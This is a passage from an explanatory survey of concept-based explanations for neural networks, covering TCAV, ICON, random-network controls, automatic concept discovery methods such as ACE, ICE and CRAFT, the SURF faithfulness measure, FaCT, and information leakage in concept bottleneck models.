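The result also depends on the layer. When Nicolson and colleagues tested "cross" for the class of solid red squares in their artificial images, the scores suggested a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next. Bad vectors were not an obvious explanation, since those for shapes were more than 93 per cent accurate in every layer. In a network trained on ordinary photographs, stripes appeared to count in favour of "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but had no apparent effect in earlier ones. The team measured agreement between layers on a scale from 0, for an even split, to 1, for unanimity. The network trained on photographs averaged 0.87 over sixteen concepts and six classes, but 14 per cent of the scores were 0.5 or lower, meaning that the direction of influence in at least a quarter of the layers was the opposite of that in the rest.

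Scores from two layers can differ and both be correct. Nicolson and colleagues prove that vectors in two layers can have exactly the same effect only if the computation between the layers has an unusual form, essentially linear except for a part that repeats along the vector. They speculate that vectors from different layers represent different components of a concept. A TCAV score therefore describes only one layer, and they recommend testing several before drawing conclusions about the whole network.

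A concept vector can also encode where the concept appears in an image. When the example pictures had stripes only on the left, the vector meant something like "stripes on the left", and its TCAV score for the class "striped triangles on the left" was high. The vector for stripes on the right often scored no differently from a random one. The team uses such vectors to test whether a network treats a concept differently in different parts of the image.

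Checking the classifier's accuracy is sometimes enough to show that a vector is not worth interpreting. Nicolson and colleagues built vectors for signs that dermatologists look for in skin lesions. When the contrast set was random skin images, the classifiers were 50 to 65 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent, still well below the 80 to 90 per cent for rulers and dark corners. An audit that compared the scores of medical signs and rulers would therefore be comparing poorly located concepts with well-located ones. Because the analyst chooses the pictures and the layer, someone who wanted a particular score could also search for a combination that produces it.

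### Presence and use

The classifier that TCAV trains also works as a linear probe, which tests whether a layer encodes a concept. Schnoor and colleagues distinguish whether a layer encodes a concept, which the classifier's accuracy addresses, from whether the model uses it, which the derivative addresses. In the two-number network, a probe could detect grass perfectly from h₂ even though the zebra score, 3h₁, doesn't depend on h₂. People still often report probe accuracy as a measure of a concept's importance.

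It is an imperfect measure even of what the network has learned to encode, because a probe can detect a concept through anything that accompanies it in the audit pictures. In the skin-cancer experiment of Rane and colleagues, this happened with the microscope lens. They argue that the problem comes from testing concepts one at a time. Their method, ICON, scores all the listed concepts together with the outcome.

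ICON divides up the variance of a layer's activations, or how much they vary across the audit pictures. It looks for the weighted combination of concepts and the weighted combination of activations that vary together most strongly. It then subtracts each from its own set of data and repeats the search on what remains. Within each combination, ICON assigns any shared variance to the concept with the largest weight and credits the next concept only with what it adds. It also reports the share of variance that no listed concept explains, which addresses coverage. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that statistics alone cannot determine which of two correlated concepts deserves their shared variance. Assigning it to the stronger one prevents many false alarms but could hide a weaker concept that matters.

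The test of ICON used 90 networks trained on simulated images, from a generator whose causal relationships the researchers had chosen. Of 100 concepts, only 15 affected the images. The other 85 could have no influence on the networks, but 60 of them correlated with one of the 15. Each method received 500 images and 30 of the concepts. The error was half the sum of the absolute differences between the true values and the method's scores, after the scores were rescaled to add up to 1. An error of 0 means an exact match and 1 means complete disagreement.

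| Layer | ICON's error | Error of the best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The seven competing methods included linear probes, two versions of TCAV and several standard measures from regression. As the correlation between the irrelevant concepts and the real ones rose from 0 to 0.6, a linear probe's scores for the irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while ICON's grew by a factor of at most 1.2.

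The comparison favours ICON in one respect, because Rane and colleagues defined a concept's true importance as the share of a layer's variance that results from changing the concept in the generator, and ICON also estimates a share of variance. Probes and TCAV measure other things, so some of their error reflects only a difference of scale, as the team concede. The best rivals were regression measures that also give shares of variance, so this objection does not apply to them, and ICON clearly beat them in the two inner layers.

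A more serious problem is that the true values in the inner layers do not measure whether the model uses a concept. Thirteen of the 15 concepts that affected the images had no bearing on the correct label, yet they count as important in any layer whose activations vary with them. A method with a low error in an inner layer has correctly identified what that layer encodes. At the output, the variance is that of the decision itself, so the result for that layer is the most informative about use. ICON did slightly worse there than partial R², a standard measure of how much worse a regression fits without a given concept.

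The skin-cancer experiments give better evidence about use, because the team controlled what each network could learn. They trained ten networks with the lens in 0 to 90 per cent of the melanoma images. At the output, ICON's share for the lens rose from about 0 in the clean network to 43 per cent. ICON's layer-by-layer results also distinguished presence from use. When the audit pictures contained lenses, the early layers encoded them in both the clean network and a network trained to rely on them, but the lens kept a large share all the way to the output only in the second network.

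They then audited the network that relied on the lens, testing it for a timestamp that had appeared in no training image. The probe's score for the timestamp rose as they made it appear more often with the lens. The score from standard concept vectors varied between 0.5 and 11 per cent across audit sets. The score from pattern-based vectors stayed at about 9 per cent, which fits the savanna example, since averaging could not remove the lens that appeared with the timestamp. ICON's score stayed below 1 per cent.

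Rane and colleagues also applied ICON to brain scans, where nobody knows the true importance of each concept. One network, trained to identify binge drinkers, was right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, while a linear probe also pointed to several health measures. When the team retrained the network on a sample in which sex no longer correlated with drinking, accuracy fell to 53 per cent. That supports ICON's result, although the balanced sample was smaller, which may explain part of the fall.

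The other network estimated a person's age. After age itself, the probe ranked employment status highest, whereas ICON attributed about 77 per cent of the variance in the prediction to age and no more than 1 per cent to any other concept. A statistical test found that the prediction depended slightly on three of eight candidate concepts when age and the other candidates were held fixed. These were the three that ICON had ranked highest after age, and they did not include employment status. Since the network had learned to predict age, ICON's results indicate that it does its task without relying heavily on the listed shortcuts, but they do not show which features of the brain it uses.

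### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it ran a very large number of tests without correcting for how many there were. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment, which passed 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, a language model, with random weights, so that it had learned nothing. Many patterns in its activations still correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a linear probe predicted this better than chance.

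Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss as a statistical error. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a classifier can learn to pick out sentences with words such as "awful". The information is present in the activations, but the network has not learned to extract it and has no trained output that could use it. The paper lists comparable findings for other methods, including sparse autoencoders, which find apparently meaningful features in random language models.

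It sorts such failures into four types. Estimation error is variation due to the particular sample or random seed, as when different random pictures change a TCAV score from 0.5 to 0.7. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, which would happen if no single direction represented stripes. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as Méloux and colleagues found with XOR. The fourth type is a mismatch between what someone measures and what they claim, as when they present a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes a concept. More data of the same kind reduces only estimation error.

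The paper considers non-identifiability the deepest of these problems. In the savanna example, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can all separate the examples from the random pictures if grass and stripes always appear together. Another thousand savanna photographs would not rule out any of the three. If no available pictures show one without the other, the paper recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit, rather than only the one the method returns.

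The paper also recommends running the same method on a network that lacks the supposed mechanism and comparing the results. The basic control is the same architecture with random weights. In the paper's tests on probes, this control eliminated some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. Twenty random networks, none of which needs training, are enough for a significance test at the usual 5 per cent level, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21. A more targeted control resets one block of layers to test whether a finding depends on what that block learned. Analysts can also shuffle the concept labels to test whether the probe is flexible enough to fit arbitrary ones.

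Another proposed control rotates a layer's activations at random. It is less useful for linear probes, because a probe can usually learn a boundary rotated to match and do just as well. It is more useful for methods that depend on individual units or on the layers that follow. The control has to suit the claim. TCAV's significance test, for example, varies the random pictures but not the network, so it cannot show whether a result depends on anything the network learned.

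The paper describes comparison with random networks as "a low bar", and the savanna example shows how a false claim can pass it. In a random network, the vector (0.6, 0.8) would point towards a higher zebra score about half the time. In the trained network it always does, so the result would look secure. The vector tracks stripes, which the trained network does use, but comparison with random networks cannot show that the label "grass" is wrong.

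## Concepts discovered automatically and whether they reproduce the model's output

TCAV and ICON can only score concepts that someone has thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* gives this as a main reason to let an algorithm propose the concepts, since the possibilities are endless and people may choose the wrong ones. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, add that concepts suggested by people might introduce confirmation bias. The algorithm finds a pattern in the activations, and a person then names it. Nobody has to label pictures in advance, but the name is a guess about what the pattern means.

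### Clustering pieces of images

Automated Concept-based Explanations (ACE) starts with images of a single class, 50 of them in the original experiments. It cuts each image into pieces at three resolutions, so the pieces range from patches of texture to whole objects. It then resizes each piece, passes it through the network and groups pieces with similar activations using k-means, a standard clustering method. ACE discards pieces that fit their cluster poorly. Each remaining cluster is a candidate concept, and its pieces serve as the example images for a TCAV score.

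ACE found some things in the image classifier Inception-V3 that an analyst might not have thought to look for. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. The team inspected 50 of the training images for that class, and 48 contained a jersey.

Thirty participants then judged the clusters, picking out the piece that did not belong 99 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for concepts that people had labelled by hand. They agreed less on names. When asked to describe a concept in one word, an average of 56 per cent of participants chose the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The difference matters because a classifier that relies on faces will behave differently from one that relies on people when given a photograph of someone's back.

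The team also tested whether the network used these concepts. When it was shown only the five most important ones, its accuracy was about 80 per cent of the original level. When those five were removed, it misclassified more than 80 per cent of the images it had previously got right. In another test, the team pasted pieces of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 classes, including zebras, the network still gave the right label more than 80 per cent of the time, which suggests that it hardly needed the parts in their usual arrangement.

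ACE cannot measure what its explanations leave out. It discards pieces that don't form a cluster, and it treats each remaining piece as a full example of one concept, however far it lies from the cluster's centre. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2021), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, set out to make this loss measurable.

### Splitting activations into parts

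The ICE method works on the last layer that still records where things are in the image. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation to express the activation at each position as a weighted sum of concept vectors, plus a remainder. Neither the weights nor the entries of the vectors can be negative, so concepts can only add to one another and tend to correspond to parts of an object.

Suppose that, averaged over positions, the activation for the zebra photograph is (4, 3, 1). ICE has found a vector (2, 1, 0), which someone names "stripes", and a vector (0, 1, 0), which someone names "horse-like outline". The best fit is

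(4, 3, 1) = 2 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1),

where the last term is the remainder. If the network computes its zebra score with the weights (0.75, 1.5, 0.6), each unit of stripes adds 2 × 0.75 + 1 × 1.5 = 3 to the score and each unit of outline adds 1.5. The contributions are therefore 6 from stripes and 1.5 from the outline. They add up to 7.5, while the network's score is 8.1. The missing 0.6 comes from the remainder, so the analyst knows exactly how much of the score the named concepts fail to explain.

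Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) show in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that ACE and ICE solve versions of the same problem. Both look for a small set of vectors that can be combined to rebuild the activations, but they allow different combinations. The researchers compared three options on the last layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, for ten classes. Instability measures how much the concepts change when the algorithm is run on a different subset of the images.

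| Technique | What it allows | Reconstruction error | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means (as in ACE) | One concept per activation | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Non-negative factorisation (as in ICE) | Any mixture without negative amounts | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Principal component analysis | Any mixture of perpendicular directions | 0.54 | 0.38 |

Principal component analysis has the lowest error of the three methods, but its concepts are unstable. Because it finds directions along which the images vary, it can also miss a feature that every image in the class shares, such as a dog's head. Fel and colleagues prefer non-negative matrix factorisation as a compromise. But all three methods have large errors, and even a low error would not show that the model uses the concepts.

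Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, work out how far errors in the rebuilt activation can affect the output. If the rest of the network can magnify a change in the activation by a factor of at most L, then

output error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

In the zebra example, L is the length of the weight vector, about 1.78, and the remainder has length 1, so the output error could have been as large as 1.78. It was 0.6. A perfect reconstruction guarantees the original output, but a poor one can also reproduce it if the lost information is information the network ignores. Kůr and colleagues also point out that importance scores computed from rebuilt activations describe the rebuilt model. When the step from concepts to output is a weighted sum plus a constant, the contributions and that constant add up exactly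 to the rebuilt model's output. That total can still differ from the original model's output. In the zebra example, the total is 7.5 and the original output is 8.1.

*CRAFT* also uses non-negative factorisation, but on square crops of the images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes how it can split a concept into sub-concepts and map where each concept appears in a picture. To measure importance, it randomly reduces the concepts' strengths and calculates the share of the resulting variation in the class score that involves each concept, called a Sobol index. In one example, ResNet-50 labelled a picture of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants, which people often wear to shovel snow. This is a plausible explanation of the mistake that a heat map would not have provided. However, "ski pants" is the researchers' reading of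 a set of crops, and the example alone does not establish that the network would have labelled the picture differently without that concept.

### Measuring what the list leaves out

To measure coverage, Yeh and colleagues define a completeness score for a whole set of concepts, since even ten concepts with high TCAV scores may not be enough to recover a prediction. A second network receives only the strengths of the concepts and learns to rebuild the activation, which then passes through the rest of the original network. The score is

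completeness = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the original network − accuracy of guessing).

If the original network is right 90 per cent of the time on ten equally common classes, and predictions from the concepts alone can reach 74 per cent, completeness is (74 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.8. The set has to be scored as a whole because some concepts are informative only in combination. In an extreme case, the output depends on whether an odd number of independent yes-or-no concepts are present, each with a probability of one half. Knowing all but one of them is then no better than guessing, so a list that omits a single concept has a completeness of zero.

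Their method, ConceptSHAP, searches for concepts with high completeness and divides the score among them using Shapley values, a rule from game theory. A concept's share is the average amount it adds to the score when concepts are added one at a time, across every possible order. If stripes alone give a completeness of 0.6, the outline alone 0.5 and both together 0.9, then stripes add 0.6 when they come first and 0.4 when they come second. Their share is therefore 0.5, and the outline's is 0.4.

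The completeness score has two weaknesses as a test of faithfulness. It counts correct labels instead of agreement with the network, so concepts that give as many correct answers as the network, but on different photographs, would still score 1. The second network, which had 500 hidden units in the experiments, can also perform a lot of computation that no reader of the explanation could repeat.

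*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) adds up concept contributions as simply as ICE does, but lets a concept occupy several directions. Stripes might need more than one, for example, if the network represents broad and narrow stripes differently. MCD groups similar activations and finds the main directions within each group, which together form one concept. An extra "concept" contains every direction that the others leave out, so the contributions now always add up to the class score. For the zebra photograph, they would be 6 for stripes, 1.5 for the outline and 0.6 for everything else, for a total of 8.1. The sum would still be exact if "everything else" contributed 8 of the 8.1, so an exact sum doesn't show that the stripes and outline explain most of the score.

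MCD's concepts can also be difficult to recognise. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) modified the method to address this in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*. Their version, HU-MCD, cuts images into pieces with the Segment Anything Model, a network trained to outline objects. It passes a mask through the classifier along with the picture, so that the hidden areas have little effect on the activations and the pieces don't need to be resized and filled as in ACE. In a study, 41 participants had to match a highlighted region to one of five concepts from the same class. They were right 70 per cent of the time with HU-MCD, 43 per cent with ACE and 31 per cent with MCD.

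### What deletion tests measure

To test whether the model uses the concepts, Grobrügge and colleagues removed them from photographs in order of importance and measured how quickly accuracy fell. They also started with hidden photographs and revealed the concepts in the same order. On 500 images from ten classes, HU-MCD did better than ACE and MCD when concepts were removed. When concepts were revealed, HU-MCD did better than or similarly to MCD, and ACE was close to random. The comparison with ACE is somewhat uneven because HU-MCD ranked the concepts separately for each image, while ACE used one ranking for the whole class.

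*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* makes two general objections to tests that delete a concept. The first is that it is unclear how to delete one. Painting a zebra's stripes grey leaves a grey, zebra-shaped patch, and filling the gap with a plausible background may restore some of what the tester meant to hide. Deleting a concept from the activations poses a similar problem because concept vectors overlap.

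The other objection is that deletion can produce inputs or activations unlike any the network normally encounters, and its response to these may be poor evidence of its ordinary behaviour. Earlier research on feature attribution showed that an attacker could hide a model's reliance on a feature for realistic inputs by changing how the model behaves on unrealistic ones. The objection is strong for altered photographs but weaker for the last layer, where the class score is a weighted sum and so responds predictably to any activation.

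Deletion tests of this kind also ignore the sizes of the importance scores and use only their order. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 produce the same order of removal as scores of 300, 2 and 1, so they get the same result. Fel and colleagues proved that, for concepts in the last layer, any method that ranks them by their contribution to the class score does as well as possible in both deletion and insertion. A good result therefore supports the ranking but doesn't show whether the scores themselves are accurate.

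### A surrogate that takes the numbers literally

SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), the measure that Kumar and Ahuja propose, instead tests whether the stated numbers reproduce the output. It works on the network's last step, where each class score is the activation multiplied by a list of weights, plus a constant. We can write the weights w as their length |w| times a direction v of length 1:

w · h = |w| × (v · h).

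In this form, the last step is a concept explanation with one concept per class. The concept vector is v, its strength in the photograph is v · h, and its importance is |w|. SURF's surrogate has the same form but uses the concepts and importance scores of the explanation being tested. As in the earlier zebra example, it multiplies each concept's strength by its importance and adds the results. The surrogate needs no training, so it cannot compensate for errors in the explanation.

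SURF measures error in two ways. The score error is the average absolute difference between the network's class scores and the surrogate's estimates of them. For the probability error, SURF converts both sets of scores to probabilities, adds up the absolute differences over all classes and halves the total. If the network gives three classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the surrogate gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the differences are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so the error is 0.4. A test of top-class agreement would count this as a perfect match because both rank the first class highest, even though the surrogate gives that class a much lower probability.

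Each measure can detect errors that the other misses. If a surrogate's class scores are all 2 higher than the network's, its score error is 2 but its probabilities match the network's. If the network gives "zebra" a probability near 1, a surrogate that does the same has a low probability error even if its scores for the other classes are wrong.

Nobody knows how faithful an ordinary explanation truly is, so Kumar and Ahuja tested their measure on three artificial ones. The first used the last layer's own directions and importance scores. The second replaced the importance scores with random numbers, and the third randomised the directions too. A sound measure should give each explanation a worse result than the one before. The network was a ResNet-50 retrained on Caltech-101, a collection of pictures in 101 categories. The table gives the probability error for SURF's surrogate and for those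 of ICE and ConceptSHAP.

| Explanation | SURF | ICE's surrogate | ConceptSHAP's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last layer itself | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importance scores | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random scores and directions | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

ICE's surrogate rebuilds the activation without using the importance scores, which is why it has a zero in the second row. ConceptSHAP's surrogate, which has about a million learned parameters, did far better with random directions than with the right ones. With random directions, it matched the network's top class 97.6 per cent of the time, so a trained surrogate can often recover that class from projections that mean nothing to a reader.

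This is convincing evidence against the two older measures but weaker evidence for SURF. SURF's perfect result in the first row follows from its design, because the surrogate has the same form as the layer it imitates. Its probability error barely distinguishes the two random explanations. Its score error separates them a little better, rising from 2.70 to 3.17.

### Seven methods with five concepts per class

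Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven discovery methods on the same network, allowing each method five concepts per class. The methods not yet described are CDISCO, which finds directions using a technique related to principal component analysis, and a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. The rank correlation in the table measures how well the surrogate reproduces the network's ordering of all 101 classes.

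| Method | Probability error | Score error | Same top class | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% | 0.002 |

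Five of the seven methods nearly always led to the right top class, but none came close to reproducing the full output. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that no existing method is faithful to the network, and they suggest two causes. First, most of the methods find concepts for one class from images of that class alone, so the concepts for "zebra" describe a photograph of a taxi badly and produce the wrong zebra score for it. Second, most of the methods never require the concepts to reproduce the class scores. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD do account for the full scores, but only by adding a remainder that nobody can interpret. Kumar and Ahuja set MCD's remainder to zero for the test because a reader would never see it.

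The verdict is fair for anyone who multiplies strengths by importance scores, but not every importance score is meant for that. CRAFT's score is a share of variation and ConceptSHAP's is a share of completeness, so neither measures how much a unit of the concept adds to the class score. If the scores are too small, the estimated probabilities come out too even, although the top class may be right. This could explain part of CRAFT's result, since its probability error of 0.878 is almost the same as that of a completely random explanation, yet it gets the top class right 90.6 per cent of the time. Small scores cannot explain the whole result, because shrinking all the scores by the same factor would not change their order, and CRAFT's rank correlation is only 0.068.

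Kumar and Ahuja, by contrast, calculated MCD's importance scores from the network's own last-layer weights, which suits SURF's surrogate. With five concepts, some methods can also use more information than others, because each of MCD's concepts can contain many directions, and the sparse autoencoder had 505 directions to choose from, shared by all the classes. The order of the methods in the table therefore partly reflects how much information each could use.

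How well each method reproduces the model's output also varies between networks. On VGG11, an older image classifier, the sparse autoencoder had a probability error of 0.567 and matched the network's top class for only 62.4 per cent of images. ICE had a slightly higher error, 0.616, but matched the top class for 93.7 per cent of images. MCD's error was higher still, at 0.738. On a network that predicts attributes of faces, MCD did best, with 96.6 per cent accuracy, while the sparse autoencoder reached 81.9 per cent and CRAFT only 19.6 per cent.

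For a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network's estimates by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6. The sparse autoencoder's error was smaller than the network's own error in estimating true ages, which was 5.14 years. Its surrogate may be close enough to give a general idea of what raises the network's age estimates, but an auditor who wants to know why the network put someone just above 18 would need a closer match.

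SURF is also limited to the last layer, because in earlier layers a weighted sum no longer describes the path from concepts to output, and it doesn't test how the concepts are named. The explanation it rates as perfect gives each class a single concept. The obvious name for the concept that produces the zebra score is "zebra", so the explanation has no error but tells the reader nothing.

### More concepts or a closer match

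A longer list of concepts should come closer to the network's output, but people can keep only a few items in mind. Researchers have usually set the number by convention, with 10 concepts in ICE and 25 in ACE and CRAFT. When Kumar and Ahuja varied it, longer lists brought little or no consistent improvement for ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and both levelled off. Kumar and Ahuja suggest using the number of concepts at which improvement levels off, since a longer list would give readers more to learn for little gain.

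Zhang and colleagues had found that ICE became more faithful as they raised the number of concepts from 5 to 50. Both results can be correct. They measured how well the concepts rebuild the activation, which is easier with more directions. SURF measures whether a reader could work out the output from the listed numbers, and adding concepts does not help if their importance scores are wrong.

The results for HU-MCD differ for a similar reason. In its own deletion and insertion tests, HU-MCD matched or outperformed MCD. It also does so under SURF when both methods have few concepts, but MCD becomes more faithful with more concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues take their results as evidence that the importance scores faithfully represent the network's reasoning, but HU-MCD's probability error under SURF is 0.384. Removing the highest-ranked concepts first can reduce accuracy quickly even if the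 contributions fall well short of the class score. HU-MCD may therefore be reasonably good at identifying which concepts matter most in a photograph but poor at showing the network's confidence or the probabilities it assigned to other classes.

### Changing the network so that the concepts add up

Zhang and colleagues mention a more radical solution, replacing the network's last layers with the approximate model. With 30 or more concepts, accuracy fell by 2 to 5 per cent, but the explanation then exactly matched the model in use. *FaCT* develops this idea into a network that computes its output from discovered concepts and can divide that output among them, even when the concepts come from an early layer.

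Its authors begin with a type of network called B-cos. An ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, adds constants and applies a further function, which makes it hard to divide the final score among the inputs. A B-cos layer has no added constants. If w is a unit's list of weights, scaled to length 1, its output for an input x is

(w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1),

where cos(x, w) measures how closely the input points in the direction of w, and B is a setting of the network. For any one input, the second factor is just a number, so the layer acts as a weighted sum whose weights depend on that input. A stack of such layers does the same.

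The authors then insert a sparse autoencoder, also without added constants, at a chosen layer. The later layers receive only the activation rebuilt from its concepts, so no remainder can bypass them. It follows that

class score = sum of the concepts' contributions,

where each contribution is a concept's strength multiplied by its weight for that photograph. In one photograph of a school bus, for example, a concept that appears to be the colour yellow contributes 4.3 per cent of the "school bus" score. All classes share the same concepts, which helps with diagnosing mistakes. When the network took a basketball scene for volleyball, concepts resembling a ball, jerseys and limbs had contributed to both scores.

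The change lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes, by less than 3 per cent across three kinds of network. That drop is measured against the original B-cos networks, so it doesn't include any accuracy lost by choosing a B-cos network over an ordinary one. FaCT also explains only the new network, so someone who has to audit an existing ResNet-50 learns nothing about that model from it.

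Even when contributions add up exactly to the model's output, a concept's contribution may not equal the effect of removing it. Suppose a photograph has stripes at strength 3 and grass at strength 4, each on its own axis, and the unit for "zebra" has the weights (1, 0) with B = 2. The weighted sum is 3 and the cosine between the input and the weights is 3/5, so the score is 3 × 3/5 = 1.8. Stripes contribute all of it and grass contributes 0. Without the grass, the input is (3, 0), the cosine is 1 and the score rises to 3. The contributions add up to the score in both cases, but grass lowered the score by 1.2 despite its stated contribution of 0, because it reduced the weight given to stripes.

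The experiments suggest that FaCT's contributions are nevertheless a good guide to which concepts matter. When the authors deleted concepts in order of contribution, the class score and accuracy fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by gradients or Sobol indices. In early layers, much of the sharp fall came from a few concepts that were active in every image and seem to represent an average activation. FaCT still did better when the authors protected these concepts from deletion. The comparison put the Sobol indices at a disadvantage, because the dictionaries contained 8,192 or 16,384 concepts and the authors could compute only a rough estimate of each index. Some of the faults of deletion tests apply here too, although the network does compute its output from the concepts that the test removes.

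Naming the discovered concepts remains an open problem. In a study with 38 volunteers, people found FaCT's concepts much easier to interpret than the individual channels of a B-cos network, but some concepts still received low ratings. The authors acknowledge that a faithful explanation may contain concepts that nobody can interpret, and that it is unclear whether a network without them would perform as well. They also tried an automatic naming tool on the basketball photograph. Its names for two concepts, "balls" and "jerseys", matched the authors' own descriptions, but for the concept they had described as limbs, the best of its three suggestions was "flexible".

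## Models trained to decide through named concepts, and the information that leaks past the names

The network in *FaCT* computes its output from concepts, but people have to work out afterwards what those concepts are. In a concept bottleneck model, the developers choose and name the concepts before training. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern neural networks and tested it on two tasks. One was grading arthritis in knee X-rays from ten signs that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs. The other was identifying 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

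### A decision in two steps

As before, the model is f(x) = l(g(x)). The concept encoder g turns a photograph into one number per concept, and the label predictor l turns those numbers into an output. To convert an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues resize one layer to have one number per concept and add a training penalty for when those numbers don't match the concept labels.

They compared three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept labels and receives the encoder's predictions only at run time. In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the predictor then learns from the encoder's outputs. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

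label error + λ × concept error,

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. With λ at zero this is an ordinary network, and a very large λ gives the same result as sequential training.

On the X-rays, all three versions were about as accurate as an ordinary network or more accurate. On the birds, the ordinary network misclassified 17.5 per cent of the photographs, the jointly trained model 19.9 per cent and the other two about 24 per cent. All three versions got about 97 per cent of the bird attributes right.

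The design also lets people correct the model at run time. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change the number for that concept and let l recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections made the models substantially more accurate. The same operation shows whether the model would still have graded the arthritis as severe without the bone spur. This explains the model's grade, not what caused the arthritis, since a concept such as swelling might help predict arthritis without causing it.

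This seems to make the explanation faithful by construction. Coverage looks complete because the photograph can affect the output only through the concept numbers. In the bird model, l is a weighted sum, so each number's contribution to a species' score is known exactly, which establishes use. Koh and colleagues suggest checking naming by measuring how accurately the model predicts each concept on new images, but even perfect concept accuracy does not rule out leakage.

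### What a correct concept can hide

Suppose the encoder outputs 0.93 for "black wings" on every crow and 0.97 on every raven. Both species have black wings, so if we read any number above 0.5 as "yes", the encoder is right about every bird's wings. But the label predictor can still separate the two species perfectly by treating everything above 0.95 as a raven. It is then relying on whatever made the encoder slightly more confident about ravens, which might be their size. An explanation that gives "black wings" a high importance for ravens would instead suggest that wing colour sets them apart from crows.

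Correcting a concept can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the model correctly identifies a crow and gives "black wings" a score of 0.93. When a user confirms that the wings are black, the score rises to 1, and the model now calls the bird a raven.

Researchers define leakage using mutual information. The mutual information I(A;B) is the amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B, usually measured in bits. If C is the true concept, Ĉ the model's number for it and Y the label, there is task leakage when

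I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y).

With equal numbers of crows and ravens, knowing that a bird has black wings says nothing about which it is, so I(C;Y) is 0. The model's number settles the question, so I(Ĉ;Y) is 1 bit. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes this from leakage between concepts, where the number for one concept says more about another than the true concept does:

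I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ).

For instance, the number for "black wings" might also indicate the shape of the bill. This can help the model make up for an error in one concept's number by using another's.

Joint training encourages leakage because it rewards the encoder for anything that improves the label prediction. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage also occurs without this incentive. They trained an encoder to predict two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on a set of handwritten digits that contained no fours or fives. The right answer was always no, so the true concept values could not distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a label predictor trained afterwards on the encoder's probabilities distinguished them with 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The probabilities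 depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four". A nine may look more like a four than a zero does, and the predictor can use that difference.

In another of their experiments, the label was positive if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true. They gave a jointly trained bottleneck model labels for only two of the concepts. Those two determine the label when they agree, but when they differ, the label depends entirely on the third. A network given the true values of the two concepts ranked a positive case above a negative one 87.5 per cent of the time. The bottleneck model did so 99.9 per cent of the time, because its numbers for the two named concepts also carried information about the third. One of the named concepts appeared more important than it was in the true rule. Adding an unlabelled number to hold the missing concept did not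 solve the problem, because the model did not reliably encode the concept there.

The concept labels can also cause problems. Koh and colleagues considered the bird attributes noisy, so they gave every bird the attributes that most members of its species have. If more than half of the crows have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them, including one photographed with its wings out of view. The encoder can correctly predict "black wings" for that photo only from other evidence that the bird is a crow. High concept accuracy on such data is therefore weak evidence that the encoder detects wing colour.

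### Restricting concepts to yes or no

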